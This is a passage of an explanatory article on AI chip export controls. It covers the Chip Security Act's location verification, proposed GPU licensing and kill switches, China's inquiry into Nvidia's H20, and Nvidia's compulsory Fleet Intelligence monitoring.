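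Accuracy depends on how close the landmark servers are to the chip. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *The Chip Security Act*, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 km) and calls this precise enough to identify the country almost every time. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* located one GPU to within 79 km in a region with many landmarks, and another only to within 298 km where the nearest reliable landmark was farther away. For a data centre in Hanoi, an uncertainty of 79 km would stay inside Vietnam, but 298 km would reach across the Chinese border. Earlier research found that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

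Timing also cannot show who is using the chip. A Chinese company could rent computing power in a Malaysian data centre while every chip stayed where its licence says. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the defence package, deals with that kind of remote access. Owners may also try to defeat any of these checks.

### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a former physicist, says Nvidia told him something different in private. In an MIT Technology Review article published on 12 November 2026, he said Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's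 Doubts* (2026).

Foster added that they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia has not confirmed his account and did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment, as Bot Mutiny also reported in *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster is one of the bill's main sponsors, so he benefits if people believe him.

Others besides Foster also suggest that location checks are feasible. According to AI Frontiers, Nvidia has publicly acknowledged that it could develop a system to send limited data about a chip's location and configuration. Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told the same outlet that Nvidia would only need to update the firmware, the basic software stored on the chip, and that he did not expect this to take much work. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that a small team has already demonstrated timing checks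 on Nvidia's H100. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to run its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, which can track processors for US government audits.

The SIA's first two adjectives are still defensible, because a demonstration by a small team doesn't show that checks would work in data centres worldwide, some of whose owners would not want them to succeed. "Potentially infeasible" is harder to defend. Inspections and company attestations need no new technology, and every version of the bill limits the requirement to techniques that are feasible when it takes effect. Cost and security are stronger objections. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law focuses on security, warning that the mechanisms could introduce new vulnerabilities.

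### From locating chips to licensing them

Foster wants to go further, and told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a bill in the new year requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs and a licence check before a chip could connect. He has not published a text, so it is unclear whether an unlicensed chip would stop working or only lose its connection to other machines. Losing the connection alone would make it nearly useless for training large models.

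Operating licences for chips have been discussed for some years. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, covered them in its 2024 report *Secure, Governable Chips*. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, also from 2024, set out a design in which a chip stays disabled unless it has an unused licence from a regulator.

For each licence, the chip produces a new random number, which its owner sends to the licence issuer. The issuer sends back a signed licence tied to that number, so an old licence cannot be reused. The chip checks the signature and runs until the licence expires. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a chip that shuts down or slows down when its key expires.

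Suppose Nvidia issued 30-day licences and learned on day 12 that a chip had moved from Malaysia to Shenzhen. It could decline to renew, and the chip would stop after 18 more days. The issuer would know the chip's last working day in advance, whereas nobody outside the F-35 programme can say with confidence how quickly a fleet would decline without American support. Shorter licences would stop a diverted chip sooner, but they would also put honest customers at greater risk, since a fault at the issuer could stop their data centres too.

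How soon this could happen depends on whether the licence check is in firmware or built into the chip. *Near-Term Enforcement* estimates that existing chips could support licensing through a firmware update within a year if they have some fairly common security features. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more resistant design, with thousands of small security blocks spread through the chip. Such chips would take years to design and manufacture, and replacing the chips already in use would take longer still. Outsiders would also have to investigate their design, the factory and the handling of the keys before they could trust the chips. The paper suggests, as an extension, requiring several independent bodies to approve each licence, so that Washington could not grant permission alone. This might reassure a foreign buyer, but it would not protect the buyer from a refusal,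 because any one of those bodies could withhold its consent.

Licensing offers exporters a larger version of the bargain in the Chip Security Act. *Near-Term Enforcement* argues that it might let manufacturers sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude, since the seller could stop the chips later. That power also makes licensing harder for customers to accept. A location check leaves the chip running, but under Foster's plan a data centre would repeatedly need someone else's permission to use chips it had fully paid for.

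## China's inquiry into the H20 and Nvidia's denial

In July 2025, while the Chip Security Act was still in committee, China's internet regulator asked Nvidia to explain whether someone could track its H20 chips and shut them down remotely.

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within American export limits. Two earlier chips for China, the A800 and H800, had slower links between processors, but new US rules blocked both in October 2023, according to Introl's *AI Export Controls*. The H20 kept the fast links but had about 15% of the processing speed of Nvidia's H100. It also had more memory, 96 GB against the H100's 80 GB. The H20 was therefore poor for training large models but good for running them, which often depends more on memory than on processing speed.

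The Commerce Department began requiring an export licence for the H20 in April 2025, which in practice stopped sales. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. In mid-July Nvidia said that the US government had promised to grant the licences. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned the company.

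The Cyberspace Administration of China said "serious security issues" had come to light in Nvidia's chips. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. It told Nvidia to explain the H20's backdoor risks and submit documents. It did not name the experts or publish any test of a chip.

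The CAC was right about the lawmakers, but the Chip Security Act would apply to future exports. Nvidia had been selling the H20 since 2024, so a 2025 bill is not evidence of what those chips contain. The remark about experts also had some basis. In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products, and technical experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. Foster also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. A Chinese official reading that article could reasonably worry about the next generation of chips. But even if Nvidia knows how to build a remote shutdown, that does not show that the company put one in the H20.

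The same day, Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors giving anyone remote access or control. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, responded with a commentary demanding "convincing security proofs".

### Nvidia's case against built-in controls

Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, gave the company's full answer on 5 August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He was addressing Washington as much as Beijing, because the people proposing kill switches were American.

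Reber's main argument is that a built-in control creates a single point of failure. Good security relies on several layers of protection, so that one mistake does not compromise the whole system. With a kill switch, an attacker who gained the ability to send the command could disable every chip that responded to it. Reber notes that Nvidia's GPUs are used in CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems as well as AI data centres.

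Attackers have stolen keys from Nvidia before. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and took two certificates the company had used to sign its Windows software. The certificates had expired, but criminals still used them to make malware look genuine. The medical scanners are a weaker example, because the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act covers only data-centre products.

His historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993. The chip encrypted phone calls but let the government decrypt them, using keys that two agencies would hold. With each call it sent a data field containing that call's key in a form only the government could read, and the receiving chip rejected calls without a valid field. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found that the check on this field was only 16 bits long. That allows only 65,536 values, so a user could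 keep trying forged fields and have one pass in less than an hour. The call would then go through, but the government could not decrypt it.

Reber says the Clipper chip's flaws could have let malicious parties tamper with the system, but Blaze's discovery mainly helped users escape the government's control. For AI chips, the equivalent would be a smuggler who defeats the kill switch rather than a hacker who seizes it. The Clipper chip is better evidence for Reber's other claim, that such controls destroy customers' trust. The government announced the chip openly, and hardly anyone outside government bought it.

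Supporters of chip tracking can answer that location verification, even by signal timing, does not need a shutdown function. Reber barely discusses this. He mentions phone-finding software only because some people had offered it as a model for a GPU kill switch. His post replies to Foster's idea of licensing chips and is a much weaker argument against the location checks in the Chip Security Act.

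He also writes that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor, but a control need not be secret. An operating licence would not be a backdoor in the usual sense if Nvidia described it in the sales contract, published its design and had the chip check a signature before carrying out a command.

Disclosure would not remove the single point of failure, however, because someone would still hold the signing key. Nvidia's GPUs already have this weakness, since they accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Someone who stole Nvidia's key could create malicious firmware but would still have to get it onto each machine. A kill switch that worked over the internet would remove that step, so Reber's objection holds for remote commands even when the buyer knows about them.

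Reber rejects the comparison with phones because phone-finding is optional software that the user controls. He writes that a hardwired kill switch would be like a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. Nvidia has since made the first half of that distinction harder to defend.

### What a buyer could check

Nvidia, like the Pentagon with the F-35, would lose sales if buyers did not believe its denial. But Chinese engineers were better able to check the denial than the F-35's customers were, because they could buy H20s in bulk and take some apart.

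Even so, they could not prove that the chip was clean. Examining its roughly 80 billion transistors means stripping the chip layer by layer, which destroys it and cannot show for certain that other chips are the same. Nvidia published the source code of part of its driver software in 2022, but much of the firmware on the chip remains closed. Attestation, a cryptographic check of what firmware the chip is running, would not help either, because it can confirm that the firmware is from Nvidia but the buyer's worry is about Nvidia itself.

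A cheaper precaution is to control what reaches the chip. A GPU has no internet connection of its own, so a remote command would have to come through the server around it. An operator could disconnect the data centre from outside networks, examine every software update before installing it, and watch for unexplained traffic. These measures wouldn't stop a hidden timer, and isolation would be awkward for a cloud company whose customers connect remotely.

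Nvidia could also let outside experts examine its code. Britain tried this with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. From 2010 a centre in Oxfordshire, which Huawei paid for and British officials oversaw, inspected the company's source code. Almost a decade later the centre's oversight board reported that inspectors still had trouble confirming that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. A similar arrangement for the H20 would probably find careless mistakes, but would be much less likely to find a switch that Nvidia wanted to hide.

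So the CAC had asked for something Nvidia could not fully supply. The regulator could have settled the matter by demonstrating a backdoor, but it has not publicly done so.

### What China did about the chips

In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Nvidia then told some suppliers to pause production. It sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October, and its finance chief said large orders had never come in.

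Beijing went on to discourage purchases of other Nvidia chips. In September the CAC told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip for the Chinese market, according to the Financial Times. In November Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese AI chips.

In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, which has the same basic design as the H20 but more than six times its processing speed. The Commerce Department set the terms in January 2026. Chinese buyers could receive no more than half the number of chips sold to American customers and could not use them for military purposes, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. The chips also had to undergo a third-party review before export, a requirement unlikely to reassure buyers worried about tampering. The Institute for Security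 and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) noted that Washington was reopening these sales just as Congress was growing more eager to restrict China's remote access to chips, and called the signals mixed.

China also sent mixed signals. Reuters reported in mid-January that customs officials had been turning away H200 chips, and two weeks later that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand, mostly for large internet companies. Bloomberg had reported that the military, sensitive government agencies and critical infrastructure would not be allowed to use them. At the end of February, Nvidia said it had not yet earned anything from the H200 in China and did not know whether imports would be allowed.

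By November the main pressure on supply came from the United States. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) explains that on 16 November the United States barred Chinese companies from renting large quantities of AI chips that they are not allowed to buy, and began requiring a licence to export such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) found that China's two sources of Nvidia computing power, rentals abroad and cards that comply with the export limits, were running short even before that rule. The black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's newer B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million.

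That price is a reason to doubt that Chinese companies were very afraid of a kill switch. Buyers of smuggled American chips cannot expect Nvidia's help if the chips stop working. Renting chips abroad is even riskier, since the cloud company can cut off a customer at any time without any special mechanism in the chip.

The Chinese government may see things differently, because it has to think about a war or a blockade. It had grounds for suspicion besides Foster's remarks. American intelligence documents published in 2014 included photographs of staff opening parcels of Cisco equipment to plant surveillance devices. In August 2025, two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. These devices were for spying and tracking, and nobody reported that they could switch anything off. The reported ban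 on H200s in sensitive agencies is consistent with a real fear about security.

Most of the other evidence fits better with a wish to promote Chinese chips. If the CAC had believed that Nvidia's design hid a backdoor, approving hundreds of thousands of H200s would have been reckless, even for private companies. The approvals make more sense if Beijing wanted to refuse the weaker H20, which competed with Huawei's chips, and accept some of the stronger H200s, which Chinese firms could not yet match. In December 2025 officials were reportedly considering whether to require H200 buyers to buy a certain share of domestic chips as well, which would not protect the H200s against a backdoor.

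Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also said on television in July 2025 that the aim was to sell the Chinese enough for their developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting and that this helped prompt the campaign against the H20. Beijing could want to avoid depending on American technology even if it did not believe the H20 had a kill switch.

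### Fleet Intelligence becomes compulsory

Four months after Reber's post, Nvidia announced monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, which it presented as an optional service for customers with many GPUs. Nvidia made the service generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

The customer installs a small program, or agent, on its servers. The agent reports each GPU's condition, and the customer sees the whole fleet on one screen. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, adds that the agent uses cryptography to verify the GPUs' integrity and that Nvidia has released it as open source. The system estimates a chip's location from server data and the time messages take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track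 GPU Locations* (2026).

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds mainly rent out GPUs, and renting from those in Southeast Asia is one way Chinese developers get access to chips they cannot buy. Fleet Intelligence lets operators verify their products' identity and location when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) audits them. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

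Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a small part of what it has sold, since Colossus, a single American data centre, opened in 2024 with about that many. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the company did not explain, among other things, when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to an operator that refuses. Nvidia also did not say whether BIS will get the data outside an audit. Voltgrid News adds that the system relies on signed reports, which work only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, both newer than the H20 and H200.

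There is no evidence that the tool can disable a chip. When Nvidia announced the tool in December 2025, the company said that it only reads data and cannot change a GPU's settings or operation. Parameter, an investment site, described the voluntary version as having no "external intervention capabilities". Nvidia did not announce any such capabilities when it made the tool compulsory.

Suppose a neocloud in Malaysia registers 1,000 GPUs and 80 stop reporting. They may be broken, or someone may have smuggled them out. Nvidia or BIS can ask questions and send an inspector, but if the chips are already in Shenzhen, they will run as well as before. Nvidia's leverage is over the operator, which will presumably want to buy more chips.

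The buyers' reactions on record are mostly about lost business. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new American rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers and risked "vilifying an entire region". But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. Foreign cloud companies objected more strongly to a separate Nvidia demand that at least 51% of their revenue come from outside China. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes one reaction: "It will definitely hurt business." They complained about losing Chinese customers and did not mention a kill switch.

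### What Huang told the Senate

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee three days after the announcement. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

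In his written statement (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026), Huang presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, but conceded that no company could stop smuggling alone. He said he did not believe Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them.

Senators pressed Huang about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that US authorities are investigating. Huang said Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. According to Mollman, he told Senator Mike Rounds that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia examine some of the equipment. The House committee says that two days earlier he could not recall why the sales had stopped. McGuire notes that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, and that Huang did not tell senators how many it had received.

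If Huang's account is right, an ordinary visit prompted the concerns about Megaspeed. Fleet Intelligence might have shown sooner that chips were missing, but only if Megaspeed had installed the agent on every server, which a smuggler has no reason to do. Nvidia's refusal to sell to Megaspeed did not stop others from supplying it.

### Did Nvidia contradict itself?

*Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that calls the November measures a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia did shift, but it has not gone back on its central claim of 2025, when Reber denied that its chips had kill switches or backdoors. Fleet Intelligence is software that customers install themselves. It is not a backdoor, and as far as anyone has shown, it cannot stop a chip.

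Nvidia has given up its promise that monitoring would be optional. Reber defended monitoring software on the grounds that customers used it with their "knowledge and consent", and contrasted optional features with hardware traps. A neocloud in Malaysia will still know about the agent, but it now risks its supply of chips if it refuses. The CAC, which mentioned tracking and shutdown together in 2025, can point out that Nvidia now requires tracking. To add shutdown, Nvidia would have to change the agent or the chip's firmware. Customers would have a fair chance of noticing a change to the agent because its code is published, but they can't inspect the firmware in the same way.
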